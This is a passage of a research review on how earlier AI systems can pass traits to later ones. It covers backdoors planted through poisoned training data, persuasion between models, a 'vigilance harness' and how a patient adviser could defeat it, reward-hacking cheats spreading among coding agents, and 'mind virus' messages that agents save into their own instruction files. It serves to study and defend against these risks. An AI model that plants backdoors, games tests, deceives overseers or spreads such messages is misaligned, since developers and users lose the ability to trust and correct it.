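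Such side effects also occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After the model was deployed, it turned out that the data had made it less honest. Anthropic used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

### How much poison it takes

Experiments disagree about how much of the training data an earlier system would have to write. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, regardless of how much clean data the models were trained on. That is one document in 4,000 for a collection of a million, and one in four million for a collection of a billion. If the result holds for larger models, a developer cannot rely on the volume of clean data for protection.

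In *Phantom Transfer*, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned answers in the training data, not their number. A preference for Catholicism was about as strong after training on 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 as after training on 4,000 out of 10,000. An attacker facing twice as much clean data therefore needed twice as many poisoned answers to get the same effect.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on the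 combined lists replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this effect. Even with 20 times as many lists, the model gave German answers at most 4% of the time.

The explanation resembles identifying a food allergy. Someone who falls ill whenever they eat bread and cheese together cannot tell which is responsible, but if they eat bread alone many times and stay well, they will suspect the cheese. Similarly, the number task and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned lists. The clean lists show that the task alone does not call for German, which leaves the name as the trigger.

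Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple formula for *L*, the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the cue is present:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the cue. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set them at 50 and 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task added, it is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. The formula does not explain why a smaller Gemma model learned the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000 of them.

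The effect also occurs outside number lists. One experiment used examples of reward hacking, each with a system prompt that asked the model to care only about passing the grading program. A student trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 7% of the time under that prompt. When the examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest showed ordinary good answers, the rate was 16%. Under a normal system prompt, the rate stayed at about the untrained model's level.

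In the German experiment, the teacher and student were copies of the same model, so the teacher was no more capable than the student. The researchers chose both the trait and the cue. They tested only small models and almost always used low-rank fine-tuning.

These results are easier to reconcile if clean data weakens only the traits it contradicts. A general fondness for Catholicism should show up in answers to all sorts of requests, so each neutral answer weakens it slightly in the student. A backdoor depends on a cue that clean data never contains, so clean examples don't weaken it and may help the student isolate the cue. The pattern has exceptions. Clarke and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned, and their own experiments required at least 500 poisoned lists.

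If this is right, an earlier system would need to write much less data to plant a narrow backdoor than to change a successor's general outlook. Anthropic came to a similar view in its April report on Mythos Preview. A developer also cannot show that a batch of data is safe by training a test model on that batch alone, because the batch may be harmful only when combined with the rest of the training data.

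A company could produce such a mixture by accident. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a student that learns from several specialised teachers, one of which has an unwanted trait. That teacher's subject could act as the cue, and the other teachers' answers as the clean data. The student might then show the trait only when answering questions on that subject, where testers may not look for it.

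### Recording who wrote the data

When a filter cannot distinguish poisoned text from clean text, a developer can still check where the text came from. Draganov and colleagues recommend keeping records of each text's source for this reason, though they did not test this defense.

The best support comes from traits that were passed on unintentionally. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had only been fine-tuned on example answers. It was prone to confusion about the date and, in a highly contrived test, to blackmail. Both traits came largely from the teacher model that had written the answers. Filtering out examples of bad behaviour often worked surprisingly poorly. Deleting some small sets of requests from the training data left the traits in place, but having a different model answer those same requests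 removed the traits.

A developer can make that replacement only with a record of which model answered which request. Such a record is fairly easy to keep for data that a company generates itself, but close to impossible for text collected from the web, where people rarely label AI-written text. Generating the replacement answers also takes computing time, and the new teacher may introduce unwanted traits of its own.

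Provenance records identify who wrote the data, but not whether it is tainted. Their main use is to limit the damage once someone has found a problem, or to limit how much of the data any one system writes. Clarke and colleagues warn that a tag or template identifying the source could act as a cue, and suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data. Developers should therefore keep provenance records separate from the text that the model reads.

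### Starting again from older text

The most thorough defence is to train the new model only on text written before the earlier system existed. If the dates are reliable, this rules out both deliberate poisoning and inherited traits, because the earlier system cannot have written any of the data. But if 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, a collection that is 99.9% old text is not necessarily safe.

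None of these studies tests such a restart. The nearest evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who left discussion of AI out of a model's pretraining text and found that the model made fewer misaligned choices. However, they chose what to leave out by subject rather than by date or author.

The developer has to pay for a complete new pretraining run, which is very expensive. The new model would know nothing about recent events unless people supplied that material separately. It would also lack the worked solutions that existing models now write for their successors, unless people wrote replacements. The developer would also need training software that the earlier system had not altered.

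Developers could apply the same idea at lower cost by training one modest model on old text and keeping it as a reference. It would not replace the commercial model, but it would give them the unexposed model they otherwise lack for checking whether a model's values have shifted. The comparison would be rough, because the two models would differ in ability as well as in exposure.

### Comparing a model before and after training

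Comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning may reveal a change that has not yet affected its behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained models on 6,000 examples each, with different proportions of incorrect answers. Misaligned behaviour appeared when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were incorrect. A pattern of internal activity linked to that behaviour was already visible at 5%, when behavioural tests detected no misalignment.

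This is encouraging, but the bad examples were plainly wrong and the researchers knew which pattern to look for. Draganov and colleagues list comparing a model's activity before and after fine-tuning as a promising defence against their own attack, but they had not tried it. Someone looking for an unknown trait would have to sort through every change the training made, most of which would be intended.

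The method needs access to the weights of both versions. A company has that for its own models, so its main expense is specialist labour, but a customer who can only send questions to a finished model cannot use the method. The first version must also be free of the earlier system's influence. If the earlier system's text was already in the pretraining data, the first version may contain the trait, in which case the comparison will show no change.

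### Auditing the finished model

Audits examine the trained model itself, so they can work even when the poison is undetectable in the data. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds on Gemma-3 students with the hidden preference for Reagan:

- An automated tool called Petri, in which one AI questions the suspect model at length and another judges the conversation, gave it scores close to those of a clean model.
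- Supplying the first words of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and letting the model continue gave mixed results.
- Direct questions, such as "What's your favourite thing?", worked best. An AI judge decided that something was off in 100% of evaluations of the poisoned model, but also in 30% of evaluations of the clean one.

Because of the false alarms, a single flag is weak evidence that a model is poisoned. If one model in 100 were poisoned, putting the direct questions to all 100 once would produce about 31 flags, 30 of them on clean models. Repeating the audit would help if it flagged clean models at random each time, because a poisoned model would be flagged every time.

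The researchers also made a version with a backdoor, in which students favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan. Neither the oracle filter nor rewording prevented the backdoor. Direct questions and supplied openings worked much less well against this version than against the simple preference. Mentioning the United States also drew out some of the preference, so the backdoor was not perfectly precise. Similarly, in Clarke and colleagues' reward hacking experiment, a system prompt that only resembled the real cue produced part of the misalignment. Auditors may therefore have a chance of finding a backdoor by trying many contexts that resemble the training data.

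Audits of this kind cost much less than a new training run, and a developer can repeat them whenever somebody thinks of a new test. A record of where the data came from makes the audits more efficient, because it helps the developer choose which subjects to test.

### Repairing what an audit finds

A broad change in attitude may be quite easy to reverse. In the persona experiments, researchers trained a misaligned model on correct answers about health, and after 35 training steps only 0.5% of its behaviour in the tests was still misaligned.

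Backdoors are harder to remove. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights by adding a steering vector to their internal activity. A vector based on general questions, which an earlier Anthropic study had used to detect such models, worked no better than a random one. No single vector disabled the backdoor throughout a family of models without damaging them. A vector built from the cue that triggers the backdoor worked better, but building it requires knowing the cue, and finding the cue is most of the defender's problem.

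## Experiments in which one model argues with or advises another

Once a later system is in use, an earlier one can influence it by talking to it. Conversation doesn't change the later system's weights, so the influence normally ends with the conversation, unless the system keeps notes or has already acted on what it was told. The later system is also better able to defend itself than a model in training, because it can compare advice with its own answer and ignore the advice.

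### Whether the stronger model wins

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether capability decides these exchanges, in which case stronger models would usually change weaker models' answers and rarely the reverse. Seven models with between 4 and 72 billion weights judged whether texts were positive or negative, whether they were sarcastic, and whether the answer to a common-sense question was yes or no, and they explained each answer. When two models disagreed, one of them (the listener) read the other's answer and explanation and then answered again. The researchers repeated every step ten times to measure how far the listener's probabilities moved, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete reversal).

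Most scores were above 0.5, so a single message often overturned an answer. The speaker had written its explanation before any disagreement arose, so it was not trying to persuade.

Larger models looked more persuasive overall, but most of that advantage came from large models persuading copies of themselves. When a large and a small model from the same family disagreed, the small Gemma and Llama models were at least as persuasive as the large ones, but the small Qwen model had little effect on the large Qwen model.

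Scores depended more on the listener than on the speaker, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between listeners and 0.10 between speakers. Being certain did not protect a model from being swayed. When judging sarcasm without a speaker, Google's Gemma model with 27 billion weights gave nearly every text the same label all ten times, yet its average score as a listener was 0.89. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B gave mixed labels to 58% of the same texts but scored only 0.28, the lowest of any listener. Across the four largest models and three tasks, more consistent models were easier to sway, with a correlation of 0.61, though this rests on only 12 data points.

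Small changes to the set-up strongly affected some models. When Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model could no longer see its own first answer, the score for Llama's influence on it rose from 0.13 to 0.76. When it could see both answers but neither explanation, the score was 0.53. The same changes had little effect on Llama. Letting a model see its own earlier reasoning is therefore a simple defence that works for some models.

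Weaker models did worse in experiments with longer arguments and known right answers. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) asked nine models exam questions and then argued against each answer for three turns. The arguments were misleading if the model had been right and corrective if it had been wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote most of them in advance. The table shows how five of the models responded.

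| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 71% |
| Qwen2-7B | 85% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 97% |

The difference between the two columns shows how well a model distinguished good arguments from bad ones. It was 34 points for GPT-4o and 2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted almost any argument. But GPT-4o still abandoned half of its right answers, mostly in response to arguments from a weaker model.

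Newer versions of the open models also tended to abandon right answers more often than older ones. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 90% of its right answers, compared with 68% for Qwen2-7B, and the rate for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose from 73% to 83% between versions. A later system may therefore be easier to mislead than its predecessor.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) is closer to the case of a weaker later system. GPT-4o wrote false arguments, and six mostly weaker models, several of them released after GPT-4o, faced up to four of these in a row without being warned. Each model's resistance score was 100 minus the percentage of its answers that changed from right to wrong. GPT-4o mini scored 72 and Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, scored 3.5. Between those scores, larger models were not consistently more resistant. Qwen2.5-7B scored 49, ahead of both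 Qwen2.5-72B (33) and Llama 3.3-70B (22). GPT-4o mini may have had an advantage, because the researchers used only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence.

### Why the studies disagree

Huang and colleagues took every argument from a single source, and Tan and colleagues took most of theirs from one. Their results show which listeners are easily persuaded, but not whether a stronger speaker would persuade more of them. Laustsen and colleagues varied both the speaker and the listener, so they could tell that the listener mattered more.

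The studies also count different things as influence. Laustsen and colleagues count any move towards the other model's answer, including a move from wrong to right. Talking to another model made answers more accurate on the sarcasm task but generally less accurate on the sentiment task, and small models gained more from large ones than large ones did from small ones. A weak model that gives way to a strong one may therefore be acting sensibly. Tan and colleagues separate moves from right to wrong from moves from wrong to right, so a high rate of abandoned right answers is clearly a failure.

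Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, ranked nine models as persuaders and as sceptics using another measure, which compares the full distribution of a sceptic's answers before and after an argument. This measure counts a loss of confidence as a change, even if the model would still give the same answer.

The task affects how easily a model is persuaded, because a model that knows the answer is harder to sway. A capable model may know the answer to an exam question, but a short text often contains too little information for any model to be sure whether it is sarcastic. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) cites earlier work in which larger models, and models trained to reason before answering, were harder to persuade, and in which models gave way more easily on subjective questions. But the models tested by Huang and colleagues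 were least resistant on medical questions, which have right answers.

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had a simulated user discuss 38 topics, most of them contested, with 13 assistants. The user's skill in arguing appeared to matter only when the assistant already had an opinion to change. If an assistant started out neutral, a weak arguer did about as well as a strong one.

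Finally, testing models with a single exchange can hide differences in how long they resist. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, 82.5% of the smallest model's changes came after the first argument, while GPT-4o mini usually resisted for several turns. Suttle and Lillis found that models' apparent persuadability changed when two opposing advocates addressed them instead of one. The two-advocate set-up is closer to debates in which strong models argue before a weaker judge.

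Greater capability most likely helps a model resist another model's influence when it includes independent knowledge of the question, and otherwise helps little. A developer would have to test the specific pair of models on the specific task.

### Agents with something to gain

Tests on newer models also found no clear ranking of persuaders. In one experiment, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users, and Smith and colleagues told one agent to get its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or threats. Without such an instruction, the agent got that slot in 2.7% of negotiations.

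| Instruction | Got the preferred slot | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36% | 35% |
| Deceive | 70% | 13% |
| Coerce | 54% | 45% |

Many of the failed negotiations involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the other agent refused. The target in these cases did not give in, but neither user got a meeting. In the study's review tasks, targets usually identified a threat and dismissed it but were swayed by false claims, so a model's resistance to pressure is little evidence that it will resist lies.

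Another experiment tested more directly whether one AI can influence another's judgement. Two agents worked on the same research problem and shared a forum, and one had a hidden instruction to steer the other, the target, in an unproductive direction. The instruction raised the share of targets that changed direction by 21 percentage points on average. When both agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase was more than 62 points, so a large effect did not require a capability gap. GPT-5.4 had little or no detectable effect as the steering agent, while Grok 4.1 Fast had a large effect on at least two of its three targets. A small model graded whether the target had changed direction, so the sizes of these effects are less certain than the overall effect.

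### An older adviser that knows the answers

In the vigilance study by Robinson and colleagues, GPT-5 advised six newer models: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5 had a different kind of advantage because it had the correct solution to every task. This makes it a reasonable stand-in for a much stronger system, at least on these tasks.

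GPT-5 could give malicious advice without inventing much. In its honest advice on a set of listings for a 1969 sports car, it urged caution about one convertible because the price was so far below the market. Its malicious advice presented the same low price as a saving of more than $40,000.

Malicious advice cut the success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average. The drop was largest on the download tasks (50 points), followed by choosing a deal (46) and choosing a code change (26). Models that did better without an adviser were not reliably better at resisting a malicious one. The correlation was weak (0.28) and could easily be due to chance.

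Of the 24 tasks, 10 were about deals, 10 about code and only 4 about downloads, so Claude Opus 4.8's 75-point fall on the download tasks amounts to three tasks. The overall fall is large and appears in all six models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but comparisons between individual models mean little.

The models rated the advice on a scale from −1 to 1, averaging −0.47 for malicious recommendations and 0.54 for honest ones. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could judge the advice but tended to trust the adviser instead. They suggest that training to satisfy users may have produced this habit.

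### How the vigilance harness works

The program they built around the model, which they call a *vigilance harness*, forces it to make that judgement at every step:

1. One request to the model extracts the recommended action from the adviser's message.
2. Another asks for a rating of that action, *v*, without showing the model the message.
3. A third asks what the model would do with no advice at all.
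4. The program uses the rating to update its trust in the adviser, λ, which starts at 0.5.
5. If the adviser's action differs from the model's own, the program follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds on its own.

Keeping the requests separate means that clever wording cannot affect the rating or the model's own choice. To update its trust, the program first applies Bayes' rule to find *P*, the probability that the adviser is honest given the rating:

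*P* = (1 + *v*)λ / [(1 + *v*)λ + (1 − *v*)(1 − λ)]

It then moves part of the way from the old trust towards *P*:

new λ = λ + α|*v*|(*P* − λ)

Here |*v*| is the absolute value of the rating, so a rating near zero changes little. The step size α, which Robinson and colleagues set to 0.5, prevents a single piece of advice from determining the result.

Suppose the model rates the first recommendation at −0.5. Then *P* is 0.25, and trust falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.5) = 0.4375. If the rating is +0.5 instead, *P* is 0.75 and trust rises to 0.5625. Three more recommendations with the same rating raise trust to 0.620, then 0.673, then 0.720. A model that succeeds 70% of the time on its own would therefore overrule the adviser the first three times they disagreed and follow it the fourth time.

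### What the protection costs

Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a simple warning that advice could be helpful or manipulative and that the model should follow only advice it believed correct. Under malicious advice, the harness raised the success rate by 36.4 points and the warning raised it by 18.1. The warning made almost no difference on the code tasks. Under honest advice, the harness lowered the success rate by 17.2 points and the warning lowered it by 15.6.

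| Protection | Malicious adviser | Honest adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |
| No adviser at all | 71% | 71% |

Honest advice raised success by 20 points without the harness but by only about 3 points with it. On these tasks, a model with the harness did roughly as well as one that ignored its adviser. These figures do not support Robinson and colleagues' description of the harness as largely retaining the benefits of honest advice.

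The figures also imply that the harness is the best of the four options only when the adviser is honest between about 61% and 68% of the time. Ignoring the adviser is better below that range, and trusting it without protection is better above it. Both limits are rough because there were so few tasks.

Part of the problem is that the deal and code tasks involved a single decision, which gave the adviser no time to earn trust. After one recommendation with a positive rating *v*, the formula gives a trust of 0.5 + *v*²/4, so the rating must be at least about 0.9 for trust to exceed a competence of 0.7. Honest code recommendations had an average rating of 0.92, and with the harness honest advice still raised success on those tasks from 67% to 83%. Honest deal recommendations averaged 0.65, and success rose only from 68% to 72%. The harness might retain more of the benefit of honest advice over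 a long collaboration.

Competence matters even more for a system that is much weaker than its adviser. Robinson and colleagues also ran the harness with τ fixed at 0.2, well below the models' real success rate, and performance under malicious advice fell to 1.4%, far worse than with no protection. This happened because the program always follows the first piece of advice, however the model rates it. Even a rating of −1, the worst possible, lowers trust only from 0.5 to 0.25, which is still above 0.2.

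The setting was wrong in that test, but it would be right for a model that really succeeds only 20% of the time. Such a model risks less by following its adviser if the worst outcome is failing the task, but much more if the adviser can direct it to do something worse, such as installing malicious software. The harness would protect the model least where the capability gap is widest.

### An adviser that earns trust first

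Each adviser in the experiments was either helpful or malicious throughout. A malicious adviser could instead give good advice until the model relied on it, and then give bad advice.

The harness is vulnerable to this because it decides by comparing trust with competence, and the latest rating affects the decision only by changing trust. For the model with a competence of 0.7, trust is about 0.80 after six recommendations that it rates at +0.5. If it then rates the seventh at −0.5, trust falls only to about 0.74, and the harness follows a recommendation that the model rated as harmful. If the model rates the good advice at +0.9, two good recommendations are enough for the harness to follow the harmful one. Blatant sabotage would still fail, because a rating of −1 always halves trust.

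A developer could close this gap with a veto on any action that the model rates below zero, however much trust the adviser has earned. Robinson and colleagues did not test such a veto. It would probably also block some good advice, since even honest recommendations on the download tasks had an average rating of only 0.05.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents would behave like this patient adviser. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), AI sellers traded in a simulated market where buyers relied on reputation. Nobody told the sellers to cheat, but when the researchers probed their intentions, they found that every seller planned to exploit its reputation near the end, when it would no longer have future sales to protect. This evidence is indirect, because the sellers were planning to profit in a market game, not to corrupt another model's judgement.

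The approach also works on real products. *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents became more likely to follow a website's harmful instructions after the site had given them genuine help that they could check. The paper also cites a study of 19 models in which more capable models adjusted their trust to signs of competence, while weaker ones trusted too much.

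Their defence adds a separate check before any sensitive action, covering where the instruction came from, whether the task needs the action and whether the user has authorised it. The check does not depend on measuring trust, and a website can never authorise an action, however helpful it has been. In their tests, this stopped every attack and the agents still completed all of their tasks. The same rule could apply to advice from a stronger model, as long as the developer can list in advance which actions are sensitive.

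### Advice that the weaker model misjudges

A stronger adviser may not need to give good advice to gain trust if it can find harmful actions that the weaker model rates highly. The harness would then increase the adviser's trust level with each harmful recommendation, and a veto based on the same ratings would not help.

Robinson and colleagues saw a mild version of this in ten puzzles of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible many moves later. The models still rated good moves above bad ones on average, but they were worse at recognising bad moves than in the other tasks. In Sokoban, the simple warning gave better protection than the harness.

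In the main tasks, the newer models could recognise most bad advice once someone made them look at it, so making better use of their own judgement solved much of the problem. The capability gap has its most direct effect when a model cannot see why an action is harmful, because it then cannot rely on its own judgement. Like the judge in Bayesian persuasion, it would need to know how the adviser chose its recommendations, or get a second opinion from a model that can evaluate them.

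The harness also needs a list of actions that the model can rate, so it can't be used when an adviser tries to change what the model believes without recommending an action.

### Training a model to resist

Developers can also try to make the model itself harder to mislead. Huang and colleagues collected cases in which a model had abandoned a correct answer, then fine-tuned it on 400 examples of responses that identified the persuasive tactic and kept the correct answer. They compared this with an instruction to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The table shows the resulting resistance scores.

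| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Fine-tuning almost solved the problem for GPT-4o mini but barely helped the Llama models, even though they had trained on their own mistakes. The difference may be partly due to the training method, since GPT-4o mini went through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service while the other models had a lightweight form of training. For most models, the instruction worked nearly as well as fine-tuning or better, and it takes almost no effort to add.

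Asking a model how confident it was did not work as a defence, and average resistance fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question type. Huang and colleagues had expected resistance to rise, because people who state their attitudes repeatedly tend to hold them more firmly. A model's stated confidence did decline step by step before it changed its answer, so a separate program might be able to use the decline as an early warning.

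These scores don't measure whether the model can still accept a correction, because every argument in the test was false. A model that never changed its answer would score 100. Tan and colleagues addressed this by training Llama-3.1-8B on some conversations in which the better reply rejects a misleading argument and others in which it accepts a valid correction. On safety questions, the model's accuracy after misleading arguments rose from 4% to 77%. They report that the model also stayed open to valid corrections, which it did not when trained only to resist.

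The result is encouraging because Llama-3.1-8B had been one of the most easily misled models in the study. However, the training and test conversations used the same seven persuasive techniques, so the model may have learned to recognise those techniques more than to weigh arguments. A stronger adviser could try techniques that were not in the training conversations.

This kind of training also gives an earlier system another way to influence a later one. GPT-4o mini wrote the replies that Llama learned to prefer, so a developer who uses an existing system to teach resistance is again training a later system on an earlier one's text.

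### Pushing a model further in its own direction

All of these defences assume that the adviser is trying to change the model's position. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the adviser agrees with the model and encourages it to go further. The researchers used two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One played a person with the background of a real respondent to an American social survey, and the other had instructions to make that person's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns. The researchers repeated this with 3,309 personas.

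In some conversations the influencer promoted a belief the target considered unimportant, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. In others it reinforced a belief the target already considered important, such as that time outdoors is good for people. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was, how it felt about people who disagreed, how much money and time it would give to the cause, and whether it would support violent protest or go to war for it. They compared the answers with those from neutral conversations about the same belief.

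Both approaches made the target more extreme on every measure, and reinforcing an existing belief consistently had the larger effect. The influence also spread to related beliefs the influencer had not targeted. Answers about the unimportant belief stayed low and fairly stable, which makes it less likely that the target was simply giving higher numbers as the conversation went on. Flattery, emotional appeals, attacks on opponents and unverified claims all worked better than neutral discussion, but none was best on every measure.

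The two models were equally capable, so the experiment does not show what a stronger influencer could do. The target was also playing a part, so it may have said what it expected such a person to say under that kind of encouragement, rather than showing a change in an assistant's own values. The risk is most direct for assistants that developers have deliberately given a user's opinions and personality.

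Even so, this kind of influence would be easy to miss, because the target never had to give up an answer. A test that counts reversals would not detect it, and training a model to hold on to its views might even make it worse. To detect it, a developer would need to measure how strongly the model holds its views before and after the conversation, and compare the change with the change after a neutral conversation.

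## Experiments on habits and ideas spreading among agents

An agent that joins a group of other agents can pick up an earlier system's habits even if no one addresses it directly, as an adviser would. It reads a log of its teammates' results, opens files other agents wrote, builds on their code and sees which answer most of them prefer. This material predates the newcomer and may outlast the agent that wrote it. It often contains no argument that the newcomer could recognise as an attempt to persuade it.

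### A cheat in the team's record

Reward hacking suits this kind of experiment because researchers can look for it in the code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to tamper with tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that checked for the test's input and returned the wrong answer.

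Vaid ran 17 experiments on six commercial models and wrote down the design and planned analysis of each experiment in advance. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. About 80% were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software marked each submission as accepted or rejected, depending on whether it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

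In the first round, 33% of the agents in these teams cheated, although the record was still empty and nobody had planted any cheats. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Most of the other models also copied the cheating. When the record contained a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

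Agents that picked up cheating from one problem's record could keep cheating on the next problem. In one experiment, agents solved a first problem and then, in the same conversation, a second one with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not carry over to the new agent.

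### What changing only the label shows

In the team experiment, agents saw the cheat and the "accepted" label together, so the result could not show which one mattered. To separate the two, Vaid put the same cheat in every record and changed only the words around it. Agents copied the cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the author.

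Acceptance is therefore one cause, probably because agents treat it as permission. But 68% is far above the rate for agents working alone, and most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution fails.

Agents also copied cheats more often when other agents had written them (48 of 84 cases) than when the experimenters had (11 of 84). Studies that use hand-written examples may therefore underestimate how easily one model's habits pass to another.

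An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. This experiment had no comparison group with an empty record. Elsewhere in the study, groups with an empty record cheated at rates from 0% to 44%, depending on their instructions, so some of the 34% might have cheated without seeing a cheat.

### When a cheat spreads and when it dies out

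Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, perhaps because no record had marked a cheat as accepted.

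In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common. They used reinforcement learning to train small models that cheated by interfering with the testing software, then gave other agents these models' programs as examples.

Suppose each agent sees *k* programs that passed the tests, and a small share *x* of all such programs are cheats. The chance that one of the agent's examples is a cheat is then about *kx*. Let θ be the chance that the agent successfully copies the cheat in that case, and *u* the chance that it passes without seeing any cheats. Among the programs that pass in the next round, the share of cheats is about *k*θ*x*/*u*. Cheating therefore grows when

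*R* = *k*θ / *u*

is greater than 1, and shrinks when it is less than 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, *R* is 0.625 for agents that pass 80% of the time without cheats, and 2 for agents that pass 25% of the time. Honest solutions dilute the cheats, so cheating spreads most easily in a group that is struggling.

In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, one cheat became more common even after the model that introduced it had left. The agents' code also included more comments justifying the cheat, and the comments became more persuasive.

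### Ideas that make agents pass them on

A cheat spreads because it helps an agent pass a test. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a *mind virus* as an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to pass it on. The researchers had a language model write candidate messages, tested how well each one spread, and revised the best ones over several generations.

In one set-up, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One had an idea in its instructions and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end. A message promoting AI supremacy spread among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily. Few agents adopted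 an idea when it had to reach them through an intermediary.

The other set-up tested whether an idea could survive a loss of memory. After two agents exchanged messages, the researchers erased the conversation, kept only the agents' files, and paired each infected agent with a new one. Each agent's files included an instruction file that the agent could edit and that the software added to its system prompt at the start of every session.

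For messages that asked agents to take an action, such as running an unknown installation script, 88% of infected agents had saved the message in the instruction file. Those agents infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that had saved it in another file did so 17% of the time, mostly because they never brought it up. After an early dip, infection rates stayed roughly constant from one generation to the next. At 55%, the number of infected agents would grow if each one met at least two new agents.

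Beliefs were harder to preserve than actions. As agents reworded a message, a claim about American dominance became a remark about the software the agents ran on. The message kept spreading, but without the original idea. Messages that required exact copying kept their original meaning.

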